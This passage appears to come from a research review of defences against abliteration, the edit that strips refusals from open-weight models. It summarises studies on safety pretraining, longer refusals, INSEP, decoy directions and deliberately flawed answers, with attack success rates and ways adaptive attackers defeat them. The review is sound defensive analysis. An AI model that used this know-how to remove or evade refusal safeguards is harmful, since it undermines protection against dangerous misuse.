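In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, whose developers had added safety measures during pretraining, when a model first learns from text. Some versions had learned only from text classified as safe. Others had also seen harmful passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful text, or example refusals. The researchers suppressed refusal in each version while it responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

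The version that combined all these measures was the most robust, refusing nearly as many harmful prompts as before. The ordinary SmolLM2 lost many of its refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six safety-pretrained versions used refusals alone. Adding refusals to the rewritten passages made the model more robust.

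The attack was also too weak to show that the combined recipe would last. It removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model with no special protection, although others have abliterated Qwen3 models successfully, so the test couldn't distinguish the defended model from an ordinary one. The test used a model of 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than most that uploaders choose.

#### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, which may be why such a simple edit can remove them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request and explain why. The training set had 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions with helpful answers.

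After abliteration, the three defended models still refused between 91% and 97% of harmful prompts, compared with 14% to 21% for the undefended ones. The edit also damaged the defended models more. After it, 89% of the defended Llama 2 model's answers were coherent, compared with all of the undefended version's.

This is the largest effect of any defence that preserves refusal, but Abu Shairah and colleagues tested the defence only against the removal of a single direction, not against retraining, optimised edits or the removal of several directions. Their models were a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023 and two Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to current releases.

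#### Practising against the attack

Developers can also simulate abliteration during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. One such method, ReFAT, cut an attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 53% to 10%, according to Young's literature review, but later tests were much less favourable.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared ReFAT and five other published defences with one of their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four kinds of weight edit and one attack that leaves the weights alone but supplies the start of a compliant answer. Because a broken model can look safe, their overall score also takes the quality of the answers into account:

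score = (1 − harm) × lowest quality measure × share of knowledge kept

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is the average, over the five attacks, of how fully the model complied with forbidden requests. The quality measures are coherence, answering the question asked and not refusing harmless requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defence | Harm | Lowest quality measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
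| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| ART, which simulates the most damaging edit | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

This model was more harmful under attack with ReFAT than with no defence, and it scored below the undefended model on five of the eight tests. AMRA appears to work when judged only by harm, but nearly half of the model's answers were incoherent or missed the question. INSEP, the new defence, makes the model's internal activity for harmful and harmless requests overlap, so an attacker has less of a difference to find.

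INSEP had the best average score on all eight models, but its developers, Brugere and colleagues, ran the comparison. They retrained every rival defence at its default settings, and most improved when they tuned those settings. They did not test attacks that retrain the model, and their attackers used largely the same prompts as INSEP's training, which may have made INSEP look stronger. Their result is better evidence against the older defences than for INSEP.

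#### Decoys and protection against retraining

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a way to plant a false refusal signal, so that an edit removes the decoy and leaves the real refusals in place. Young reports that it reduced the success rate of a Heretic attack on a Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%. But an attacker who adapts to the decoy can raise the rate back up to 65% (Russinovich, *Fool's Gold*, 2026). Developers can't change a model after releasing it, so the 65% figure is a better guide to how long the protection would last.

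Other defences aim to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested abliteration against them. In Young's summary of that study, the attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on protected versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compared with 99% without protection. A defence against one of the two main ways of removing refusal may therefore do almost nothing against the other, which an uploader could use instead.

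Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that an attacker gains less by removing its refusals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can restore that knowledge. They consider it more promising to leave the dangerous material out of the pretraining data, though developers can't be sure of finding all of it. Both approaches would reduce the dangerous knowledge in a refusal-free variant, but they wouldn't delay the variant, because the refusals would be as easy to remove as before.

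### False answers instead of refusals

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the answers they then get unreliable. Fool's Gold trains a model under simulated abliteration to answer dangerous chemical and biological questions fluently but with a critical error. Unless it is abliterated, the model still refuses these questions.

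Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to test whether training can tie a behaviour to the edit in this way. Russinovich suppressed Qwen3-14B's refusals while training it to produce the phrase, which then appeared in 0.55% of the model's answers before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. When Russinovich trained the model in its normal state instead, the figures were 78.31% before the edit and 0.14% afterwards.

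The full defence met its targets on seven of eight models, including several with a mixture-of-experts design. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of the seven models' answers to dangerous questions, depending on the model, contained an error that would make the procedure fail, as judged by GPT-4.1. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack. The range partly reflects differences between the original models. Without the defence, 45% of gpt-oss-20b's answers already contained a fatal error.

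However, an attacker can combine many answers to the same question. Russinovich did this and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions tested on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Retraining Qwen3-14B on answers from another altered model reduced its rate of fatal errors from 83% to about 30%. The defence also has no effect when someone gets past the refusals with a clever prompt, and it is useless if an undefended copy of the same model is already public.

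False answers carry their own risk, because people download altered models for many reasons and may not know about the defence. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have made a procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

Fool's Gold would probably not lengthen the lag by the usual measures. An uploader would find that the edited model complied with nearly everything and publish it as quickly as before. The model would also pass a test that counted refusals. Only a test of whether the answers were correct would reveal the defence, so it could delay the first useful variant without changing the dates of the first upload or of wide use.

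### Defences in major releases

No major open-weight release is known to have included one of these defences, so there is no lag to compare with those of ordinary models. Developers don't always disclose enough to tell. Hadetskyi and colleagues, for example, list the safety training of both Mistral models in their study as undisclosed. The experiments on longer refusals, INSEP and Fool's Gold each added the defence to a model that was already public. They show how the defence performs against chosen attacks, but not how long uploaders would take to defeat it.

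Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest real case, but its short lag doesn't test these defences because Moonshot AI reduced the model's hacking ability, which is different from protecting its refusals.

A defence could add weeks to the lag if it defeated every available tool and demand for the model was high enough to make a new method worth developing. The delay would probably not recur once a public tool included that method, as with the software support for Mixtral.
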